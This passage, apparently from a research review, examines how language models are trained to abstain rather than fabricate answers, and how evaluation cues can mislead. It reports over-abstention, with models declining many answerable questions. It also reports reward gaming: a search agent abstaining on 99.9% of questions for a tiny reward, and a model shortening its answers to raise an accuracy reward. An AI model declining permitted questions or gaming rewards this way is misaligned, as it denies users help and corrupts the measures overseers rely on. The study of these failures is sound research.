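The two studies may disagree because their negatives allow different shortcuts. The medical network sees only a question. If every negative is about history or general medicine, it can reject them all by topic without learning that a question about the prostate is out of scope. Ahmed and colleagues show the same question with correct and incorrect images, so the model can't decide whether to answer from the question alone. Even if the incorrect image is random, the model has to compare it with the question. Blank images don't require this comparison, because the model can recognise them without the question. After training on correct and blank images,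 the mirage rate on wrong images was still 91.6%. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that matching each unanswerable input with an answerable one may matter more than making every negative hard.

### What carries over to false answers

A wrong image changes the input, and so the decision the model has to make, while a different rejected answer changes neither. The finding that random images work about as well as structured ones therefore doesn't show that distant fabrications work as well as near misses, and the medical network's need for hard negatives isn't evidence that near-miss fabrications help.

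Franzone and colleagues used false answers as rejected responses. Their legal data includes 347 pairs that prefer an abstention to an attempted answer when the supporting passage is missing. But they never varied the kind of answer or compared training on random passages with training on retrieved ones. Their test measured whether a model ranked the abstention above the answer, not whether it abstained. A model could also have identified the preferred response by its length, since the abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104.

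One result from the image study does bear on training with pairs that rank a true answer above a fabrication. The first stage of the full method trains the model only to match a question with the correct image among several wrong ones, with no examples of declining. Used alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this stage didn't teach the model what to do when no candidate was right, and it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

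Altered questions, like the plausible answers in SQuAD 2.0, could also supply near-miss fabrications for preference training. After a developer changes "Where was Mia Holdner born?" to "Where was Max Holdner born?", the old answer, "Leeds", becomes a plausible false answer to the new question. The developer could then train the model to prefer "Leeds" over abstaining for Mia, and abstaining over "Leeds" for Max. A model couldn't satisfy both pairs by always abstaining or always rejecting "Leeds", so it would have to compare the name in the question with the name in the notice. None of these studies trained on such matched pairs.

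## Refusal tuning without fabrications, and the cost of over-abstention

Developers can also teach abstention without writing any false answers. They ask the model questions with known answers, find the ones it gets wrong, and run SFT with "I don't know" as the target for those questions. They use the model's fabrications only to choose which targets to change. Papers call this refusal tuning, although it trains the model to abstain, not to refuse harmful requests. Its main drawback is over-abstention, but it takes much less work than generating and checking near-miss fabrications, so those are justified only if they give better results.

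### From wrong answers to "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out the best-known early recipe:

1. The model answers each training question once.
2. If the answer matches the reference, the question counts as certain. Otherwise it counts as uncertain.
3. The developer keeps the reference answer as the target in both cases, and adds "I am sure" to the certain ones and "I am unsure" to the uncertain ones.
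4. SFT trains the model on these targets.

For Mia Holdner's birthday, the target would be "1 April", followed by a statement that the model is unsure. This still trains the model to produce a date it doesn't know. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later work on refusal tuning mostly uses that version.

A single answer is a rough test of knowledge. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, step 2 still has a 20% chance of marking that question as uncertain. The original tests also couldn't reveal much over-abstention. On three test sets made up entirely of unanswerable questions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way declined at least 95% of the questions, compared with at most 35% after ordinary SFT. A model that declined everything would have scored 100% on these sets.

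Over-abstention appears when a test includes questions the model knows. Cheng and colleagues' model declined 43% of them after SFT on "I don't know" targets. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that retrieved passages can make over-abstention worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with R-Tuning, using "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions, and then tested it with different passages in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of known questions each model declined.

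| Passages in the prompt | Before training | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5 | 67.8 | 27.0 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.0 | 6.6 | 17.1 |

Given ten irrelevant passages, the R-Tuning model declined two thirds of the questions it could answer from memory. Only 52% of its abstentions were on questions it couldn't answer from memory. The published rates imply that about half of all the questions were of this kind, so abstaining at random would have been almost as accurate. The model's R-Tuning training included no passages, which may explain much of this failure.

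The last column shows a model that Zhou and colleagues trained with irrelevant passages in every prompt and with "I don't know" as the target response only where the model lacked the answer. It handled irrelevant passages better but abstained needlessly more often when one passage contained the answer. Adding training examples with relevant passages removed nearly all the needless abstention, but the model then abstained on only 6% of questions even when every passage was irrelevant.

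### What over-abstention costs

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions. If it never abstained, it would answer 700 correctly (the known questions) and 300 incorrectly (the unknown questions). Refusal tuning raises its abstention rate from 30% to 80% on the unknown questions and from 2% to 20% on the known ones.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 686 | 560 |
| Wrong answer | 210 | 60 |
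| Abstained on an unknown question | 90 | 240 |
| Abstained on a known question | 14 | 140 |

The training prevents 150 wrong answers but also loses 126 correct ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 126/150 = 0.84 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A medical service would probably accept that trade, but someone brainstorming quiz questions might not.

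The break-even ratio also depends on what people ask. If the model knew 900 of the 1,000 questions and its abstention rates changed in the same way, it would lose 162 correct answers to prevent 50 wrong ones. That trade would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were more than 3.24 times as bad as losing a correct one. If the model knew only 500, the break-even ratio would be 0.36. The same trained model could therefore be useful for obscure questions but a nuisance for common ones. As models learn more facts, a given rate of over-abstention loses more correct answers.

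### Conflicting labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, traced over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data. "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" and "When is Albert Einstein's birthday?" look much alike to a model, but one has "I don't know" as its target and the other has a date. If the model can't tell such questions apart, it may decline both. They call this a static conflict, and measure it as

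conflict rate = (unknown questions that closely resemble a known one) / (all unknown questions),

where two questions closely resemble each other if the cosine similarity of the model's internal vectors for them is above a threshold such as 0.97.

A dynamic conflict arises because SFT can help a model recall facts it already holds. A question it got wrong before training may become answerable partway through, while its target is still "I don't know". To look for this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it answered most reliably. Among questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the correct option's probability had been below one half, that probability rose for 69%, though a rise doesn't mean the model learned to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, where the model had to produce the answer itself, their counts show an improvement on only about 12% of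 such questions, so this conflict may matter less for questions like Holdner's birthday.

Their method, CRaFT, drops any unknown question on which the model did at least as well after the brief training as before. Of the remaining questions, it keeps the unknown ones with the least consistent answers and the known ones with the most consistent answers. This widens the gap between the two groups, but it also tends to exclude confident errors. If all ten sampled answers were 2 April, they would be perfectly consistent, and CRaFT would probably leave the question out of the abstention data.

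The table gives percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Training | MMLU: correct | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 69.5 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 |
| Refusal tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues present as a remedy for over-abstention, gave fewer correct answers than plain refusal tuning in seven of their eight comparisons. On MMLU, abstentions rose from about 15% to 37%, while correct answers fell by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0. CRaFT is therefore the better choice there only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.88 times the credit for a correct one.

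They judge it a success because of their metric, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

THS = C − W × (C₀/W₀),

where C and W are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the same percentages before it. An error therefore costs C₀/W₀ correct answers. For Llama-3 on MMLU that is 66.8/33.1, or about 2, which is high enough to favour CRaFT. For the older Llama-2 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it is only 0.41. The price of an error comes from the original model's accuracy instead of from the harm that an error would do.

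Over-abstention may also explain only part of the loss from refusal tuning, because ordinary SFT, with no "I don't know" targets, had already cut correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. All the refusal-tuning runs used four unknown questions for every known one, and a more even mixture might have produced less over-abstention.

*GRAIT* (2025) also aims to reduce fabrication without causing needless abstention, but it tests the model's knowledge differently. It uses the model's answers together with gradients, the changes that a training example would make to the model. The gradients help select and weight the training examples.

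Developers can also choose which training responses to change based on their expected effect on abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each example in an SFT set influenced a model's tendency to abstain, then rewrote the responses to the most influential 2.5% as abstentions. Across four models, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions more than rewriting the same number of random examples. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect. The researchers found no systematic loss of precision, so rewriting a small number of well-chosen examples may be enough.

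### Training only on what the model can recall

Refusal tuning changes the targets for questions the model gets wrong. Knowledge-aligned SFT applies the same idea to individual claims within long responses. The most effective version in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is Recall Rewrite, in which a language model splits each training response into claims and writes five questions about each. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.

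Another model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If a biography says that Holdner was born in Leeds on 1 April and the base model recalls only the city, the new target omits the date. If too little remains to answer the request, the target becomes an abstention.

Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 conversations and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the result. They tested it on UnknownBench, which includes two of the sets used for R-Tuning but pairs the unanswerable questions with an equal number of answerable ones. Precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is again the share of those questions on which the model abstains. Because the two groups are the same size, these figures also give the rate of needless abstention:

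needless abstention = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Question set | Training | Precision | Recall | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | Ordinary SFT | 83.1 | 56.6 | 11.5 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 74.0 | 64.1 | 22.5 |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | Ordinary SFT | 79.0 | 43.9 | 11.7 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 71.4 | 66.3 | 26.6 |
| Real queries with invented words (RefuNQ) | Ordinary SFT | 67.7 | 50.7 | 24.2 |
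| | Recall Rewrite | 62.6 | 79.1 | 47.3 |

Recall and F1 rose on every set. But needless abstention roughly doubled, and on RefuNQ the model declined to answer almost half of the answerable questions. Precision fell by only 5 to 9 points, which makes the increase in needless abstention look much milder.

Its biographies showed a similar trade-off. Recall Rewrite raised the model's FActScore, a measure of factual support, from 34.1 to 76.4, but this version of the score treats an abstention as fully supported, and the model abstained on 252 of the 500 people. For the people it wrote about, the share of supported claims rose from 36% to 56%, while the number of supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the abstentions were about people on whom the ordinary SFT model had fabricated, so they were mostly justified.

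They also varied the share of known claims in the training responses, keeping the same 302 abstention examples in every run. This comparison is relevant to whether training a model on true answers it doesn't know makes it guess.

| Factual claims in the training responses | Abstentions on 500 biographies |
|---|---|
| All known to the model | 214 |
| Half known | 13 |
| None known | 4 |

The abstention examples had almost no effect on biographies when the other responses contained facts the model couldn't recall. This suggests that such responses do teach a habit of answering, which Kaplan and colleagues' experiments weren't designed to detect. The runs also differed in the number of claims per response, and they covered one model and one dataset. If the result holds more widely, adding pairs that rank an unfamiliar true answer above a fabrication could undo abstention training on other questions.

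### Rewards for the model's own errors

All these methods fix the labels before training begins. Reinforcement learning can update them as the model changes, because it scores fresh answers at every step. *TruthRL* (2025) combines the three-way reward that Pan and colleagues started from (1, 0 or −1) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. Training makes a reply more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

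Suppose the model gives eight replies to each of two birthday questions. For Mia Holdner, six are wrong dates and two are "I don't know", so the average reward is −0.75. For Albert Einstein, six are right, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", so the average is 0.625.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage for Holdner | Advantage for Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | (none sampled) | +0.375 |
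| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.75 | −0.625 |
| Wrong date | −1 | −0.25 | −1.625 |

The same rewards make abstention more likely on the Holdner question and less likely on the Einstein question, without anyone labelling either as known or unknown. A binary reward treats abstentions and wrong answers alike, so all eight replies about Holdner would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. *TruthRL*'s three-way reward raised abstention on one group of questions during training and lowered it on another.

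The wrong dates here are on-policy negatives. If the model says 2 April most often, training lowers the probability of that date most often. If the model then switches to 17 September, the new error soon appears in the samples, where training can lower it too. But if the model never abstains in the samples, training has no abstentions to reinforce. An initial round of SFT can get the model to abstain in some of them.

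Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, started this way with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then ran GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable because of problems such as a missing condition. Their rewards depend on a label for each question:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains what is missing |

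A correctly formatted response earns a further point. On answerable questions, these rewards score a wrong answer above an abstention, which reverses the incentive in *TruthRL*. Holdner's birthday is answerable in principle, so a model trained on it with these rewards would learn to guess. The method suits questions that nobody could answer from the information given, but it doesn't teach a model to abstain where its own knowledge has gaps.

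Liang and colleagues tested what the penalty for needless abstention does. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 (full method) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| Full method without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

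Without a penalty, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. The full penalty cut this to 20.4%, close to the rate before training, while keeping most of the gain on unanswerable questions. The full method was also more accurate than the original model. The last row is a better baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost to abstention, because that model was also trained on mathematics. It answered 10 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly than the full method did.

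### When a search agent stops searching

A small reward for abstaining can also make a model stop answering entirely. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a fixed amount. Some runs started from the ordinary chat model ("from scratch"). Others first had a round of SFT on 5,000 searches by a stronger model (a "cold start"). The wrong-answer column below is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

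| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no examples of abstention | 53.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT, 10% abstentions | 52.5 | 36.6 | 10.9 |
| SFT, 20% abstentions | 51.2 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| SFT, 30% abstentions | 50.5 | 38.8 | 10.7 |
| From scratch, no reward for abstaining | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 |
| From scratch, reward of 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Cold start, no reward for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
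| Cold start, reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Cold start, adjusted reward | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, an agent should abstain only on questions it gets right less than 5% of the time. Yet the agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions, even though the same model learned to answer about half of them correctly when abstaining earned no reward. Zhang, Fan and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the easier action, since a search takes many steps and an abstention takes one.

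The way GRPO scales rewards may be a further reason. It usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight attempts are wrong answers and one is an abstention, the abstention is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, a tiny reward could therefore push the agent towards abstention as hard as a large one. Once every attempt is an abstention, there are no correct answers to reinforce. None of the cold-start runs collapsed, even with much larger rewards, perhaps because those agents found correct answers from the beginning.

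SFT had the opposite problem. The agent's abstention rate stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the training examples were abstentions. Those examples came from the stronger model, which may not fail on the same questions as the agent. But when the agent did abstain, it was mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. With 10% abstention examples, it lost 0.5 points of correct answers and avoided 10.4 points of wrong ones, so the training is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 0.05 of a correct answer.

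The remedy adjusts the reward to each question. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang, Fan and colleagues estimate the chance p that an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3 and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.70, well above the 0.30 that the agent can expect from answering. With γ at 0.2, the setting they preferred, abstaining earns only 0.21, so answering is better. At this setting the two are equal when p is about 0.25. A second adjustment lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often in a batch than the estimates predict, and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

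The adjusted reward prevented about as many errors as the fixed reward of 0.2 and kept 4 points more correct answers. At an error penalty of about 0.15, it matches the cold-start agent that earned nothing for abstaining, while the fixed reward matches that agent at 0.39. Training from scratch with the adjusted reward also avoided the collapse, giving 45.9% correct answers and 24.6% abstentions. Running the agent on every training question to estimate p takes extra compute, and γ still needs tuning for each model and dataset.

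### Good evidence that looks bad

Hard positives are another way to limit over-abstention. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026), the searcher role collects passages and the generator role answers from them or abstains. The generator is rewarded for answering correctly when the passages are sufficient and for abstaining when they aren't. The searcher is rewarded only when the passages are sufficient and the generator answers.

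The generator easily learns to abstain when the evidence is poor, but to earn a reward when the evidence is good, it must both choose to answer and answer correctly. It can therefore become too strict and reject any evidence that isn't clean. To counter this, Park and colleagues add irrelevant passages to sufficient ones. In the running example, they would place the notice of Mia Holdner's birth among notices about other people, and the correct response would still be "1 April."

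They explain the effect with a simple model in which the generator answers whenever the difficulty of the evidence is below a cut-off. If all the sufficient evidence in training is easy, raising the cut-off adds attempts on insufficient evidence without adding correct answers, so the best policy is to keep it low. Adding enough difficult but sufficient evidence makes a higher cut-off worthwhile.

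During training without the hard positives, the generator answered substantially less often when it should have. Its average exact-match score across seven test sets also fell, from 47.2% to 44.6% for Qwen3-8B. But Park and colleagues had turned abstention off for that test, so the 2.6-point drop reflects worse answers, not needless abstentions. Training with irrelevant passages could have improved the answers even if the generator had never been able to abstain.

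This advice is compatible with CRaFT, which removes borderline examples, because the two deal with different kinds of difficulty. The notice about Mia is in the prompt, where a careful reader can find it. But a question about her birthday doesn't show whether the model has stored the date, so the model must rely on internal signals that may be weak. The labels also need to be right. Park and colleagues counted a set of passages as sufficient if one contained the text of the correct answer, so a notice that Max Holdner was born on 1 April could count as evidence for Mia's birthday.

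### What a trial has to report

The same training can improve results on one common measure but not on another. The table shows several such measures for the example with 700 known and 300 unknown questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct answers out of all questions) | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Precision of answers (correct out of those attempted) | 76.6% | 90.3% |
| RA-F1 (harmonic mean of the two above) | 72.4% | 69.1% |
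| THS | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| Percentage correct minus percentage wrong | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Abstention recall | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Abstention precision | 86.5% | 63.2% |

Zhang, Fan and colleagues chose γ using RA-F1, which this training would slightly lower, though it would greatly raise THS. If researchers report the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group of questions, readers can calculate any of these measures and decide for themselves how heavily to penalize errors.

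The questions should keep the labels they had before training. A control run with the same questions but no abstention targets would separate over-abstention from the general effects of training, as in the last row of the *Abstain-R1* results. Trials should also use more than one mixture of known and unknown questions, or at least report the break-even cost for several mixtures.

### Whether near misses add anything

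None of these trials added near-miss fabrications to a method that already learned from the model's own errors, so they don't directly measure the benefit of doing so. There are reasons to expect it to be small. Refusal tuning uses an error only to identify a question to refuse, and "17 September" does that as well as "2 April". Reinforcement learning already targets the model's most frequent errors, while a near miss written by another model may be an error the trained model would never make.

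Near misses might be more useful for training or testing the systems that assign the rewards. If a grader accepts "2 April" as a match for "1 April", reinforcement learning will reward the fabrication, and a grader trained only on crude errors may fail to distinguish the two dates. Near misses might also help when sampling is too expensive, or when a model fabricates so rarely that a few samples per question seldom include a fabrication. In that last case, a developer could compare the work of writing and checking near misses with the work of drawing more samples until real errors appear.

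## Whether models learn their own ignorance or a shallow cue

Suppose that a model used to answer "2 April" when asked for Mia Holdner's birthday, and after abstention training it replies "I don't know". The training may have taught it to use an internal signal that it doesn't know who Holdner is. Or the model may have learned a shallow cue, a surface feature such as the word "birthday" that happened to predict the right response in the training data. Test questions from the same source as the training data can't separate these explanations, so the test needs questions that change the cue without changing the model's knowledge.

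| Question | Response from a signal of ignorance | Response from the cue "birthday" |
|---|---|---|
| When is Mia Holdner's birthday? | "I don't know." | "I don't know." |
| When is Albert Einstein's birthday? | "14 March." | "I don't know." |
| Where was Mia Holdner born? | "I don't know." | An invented city |

### Signals of ignorance inside models

Models do seem to contain signals that training could use. The early evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between, then scored each feature by

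separation = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it).

The best features worked for all four entity types and appeared in the middle layers. One activated on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", all near misses for famous names. Another activated on known entities instead.

These features also affected behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even on a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-entity feature instead, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal internal vectors, so they show what the features can do more than what they usually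 do. Removing the unknown-entity feature greatly reduced abstention, which is better evidence of its normal role. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

The features came from the base model, before chat training had taught it to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training taught the model a new response to a signal it already had. If so, abstention training doesn't have to create self-knowledge from nothing.

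Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, and known-entity features suppress that response, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many fabrications happen when this suppression goes wrong. A model that had often seen Holdner's name, but never her birthday, might recognise her and then guess.

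A model can therefore recognise an entity without knowing the fact it is asked about. The forum post gives the example of Gemma 2 2B, which confidently links the Eiffel Tower to Dubai in Arabic. Ferrando and colleagues also found other features that seemed to represent uncertainty and that predicted wrong answers. These features might be more useful for questions about familiar people.

#### Abstention and safety refusals

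Training could also strengthen a general tendency to decline. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared abstention with the refusal of unsafe requests, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unsupported, an unsafe request, and a slightly edited version of each that a model should answer. They tested three open chat models and versions they had trained further to abstain (using CRaFT) and to refuse unsafe requests.

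For each of the two kinds of refusal, they measured the average difference between the model's internal vectors for prompts it declined and matching prompts it answered. The two average differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell declined prompts from answered ones. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models, where chance is 50%.

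| Probe trained on | Tested on abstention | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 94.7–96.2% | 58.0–63.1% |
| Safety refusals | 80.5–86.3% | 81.6–86.1% |

A probe trained on safety refusals worked about as well on abstention as on safety refusals, but a probe trained on abstention worked less well on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that the model decides to decline before it determines the reason. Pushing the model's vectors toward either safety refusal or abstention generally made it decline more prompts that it should have answered. A model could thus learn to prefer "I don't know" to "2 April" partly by becoming more likely to decline any prompt, which would be another cause of over-abstention. Safety training followed by abstention training substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the opposite order preserved both.

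These probes may not detect ignorance itself, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended. The vectors therefore differ in what the model was about to do as well as in what it knew. The part specific to abstention stood out only in the final layers, where it favoured words such as "presently" over words such as "illegal" and "privacy", so it may concern how the model phrases its reason for declining. The middle-layer features in Gemma are better candidates for a signal of ignorance, because they respond to the name before the model begins its reply.

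### Answer length

Training won't necessarily use a signal just because it exists, especially if something simpler predicts the label, as length often does. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers were right. The table gives each detector's average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
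|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model finds its own answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how far sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how far their internal vectors differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. The best detector still beat the best measure of length on both models, but only by two or three points. Some detectors may mostly be measuring length, since Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on one model and 0.89 on the other. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations. An explanation of why the model can't answer is usually longer than a name or a date, so refusals could account for some of the length effect.

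In preference data, the strength of length as a cue depends on which responses are paired. "1 April" and "2 April" have the same length, so a model can't use length to choose between them. An abstention is often much shorter than the fabrication it replaces, as in the legal data from Victoria, so a model could satisfy most pairs by learning to give short answers.

Reinforcement learning can reward brevity directly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a long response full credit for accuracy only if every claim in it had support. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, a response with 15 claims gets full credit 46% of the time, and one with 5 claims gets it 77% of the time. After training, Qwen3-4B's share of correct claims on LongFact, a test of long answers, rose from 90% to 96%, but the number of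 claims per response fell from 22.6 to 11.2, even though the reward included a penalty for thin answers. Adding a reward for making more claims lengthened the responses late in training but lowered their accuracy.

### The generator's style

When a language model writes every fabrication and people write every true answer, a model in training can succeed by recognising who wrote what. This seems to have happened to the retrievers that scored near zero after training only on machine-written negatives. It could also explain some of HaluCheck's results. (The 1-billion-parameter version learned something cruder still, calling nearly every answer false.)

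One way to check for a shallow cue is to test on fabrications from a different generator. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a set of peer reviews of machine-learning papers in which a language model had inserted false claims, such as a wrong number or a complaint that a baseline was missing when it was present. They trained detectors on errors written by Qwen3-32B, then tested them on errors written by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Detection F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

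The detectors therefore didn't depend much on Qwen's particular style. They could still have learned a style that all three generators share, because in every version a machine rewrote the false sentences and people wrote the others. Ruling that out requires testing the detectors on errors made by people.

### Question topic

A detector can also do well by learning which tasks produce the most errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal states on RAGTruth, a set of model outputs from three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured records into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its outputs on the records task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags every output from the records task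 and nothing else did almost as well as the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Flag everything from the records task | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746 |

On individual tasks, the token version of ReDeEP scored 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for records, the last of which is worse than guessing. The records are in JSON format, which a simple probe could identify from the model's internal states without error. When the researchers fitted detectors to RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, every method scored close to 0.5.

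The same caution applies to signals of ignorance, since a probe that seems to detect a model's uncertainty may instead be detecting the task. Simple probes trained within one RAGTruth task reached 0.64 to 0.69 on that task, so some real signal may remain, but it didn't carry over to other data.

Abstention data has a similar imbalance because models know capitals better than birthdays. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unknown questions in a training set ask for birthdays and 900 of 1,000 known ones ask for capitals. A model that abstained on every birthday question and answered everything else would be right about whether to answer 90% of the time, but it would withhold Einstein's birthday even if it knew the date. Dubanowska and colleagues studied detectors, not abstention training, but models trained to abstain have failed in related ways. The image model trained on generic refusals declined mostly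 when test questions resembled its training questions, and in SQuAD 2.0 a word such as "never" often indicated that a question was unanswerable.

### The prompt's wording

An instruction in the prompt can also be a cue. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which only half of the prompts told it to reply "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to abstain only when the instruction was present.

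If this experiment used reinforcement learning, as the main experiments did, the failure may have occurred because reinforcement learning can't reinforce abstentions the model never produces. The model probably abstained sometimes when given the instruction, but it may never have done so without it. SFT that included abstentions without the instruction might have prevented the failure.

Wang and colleagues don't name the model used in this experiment or say how it scored without the instruction before training, so the zero might reflect a failure to learn rather than the loss of an existing ability. They also report that the trained Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies, although its abstention training had used only short questions. It's unclear whether those requests included the instruction. If they didn't, abstention can sometimes spread to new kinds of requests without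 it.

Some other models also respond strongly to instructions. An instruction to decline when the image lacked evidence more than doubled the abstention rate of the untrained InternVL3-8B, while an instruction not to use missing tools hardly changed ReCall-7B's behavior. In their work on citations, Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of the same request on 150 references. Depending on the model, changing the wording shifted the share of genuine references wrongly flagged as fabricated by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models' ranking barely changed. Comparing two abstention methods under different prompts could therefore be misleading.

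A prompt's wording can also determine whether a model calls an unfamiliar paper fake or appropriately abstains. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references in the main test, which mostly covered papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake. When Kim and colleagues reminded models of their training cutoff dates, the models wrongly flagged fewer genuine references, mostly because they abstained instead.

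### Synthetic and natural errors

All of these cues are more dangerous when training and test errors come from the same process. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers build and score hallucination detection tests, sorts the tests by where their errors come from. The last column applies these categories to abstention training methods.

| Origin | How the errors arise | Comparable training data |
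|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes them while doing the task normally | Wrong answers sampled from the model being trained |
| Semi-natural | A model makes them under conditions that invite errors | Answers given after the supporting passage has been removed |
| Synthetic | Someone inserts them or instructs a model to write them | Near-miss fabrications |

Belikova and Rykov warn that synthetic errors may reflect how they were constructed, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on natural errors. They base this on an analysis of the tests' design and don't measure how much performance differs between the two.

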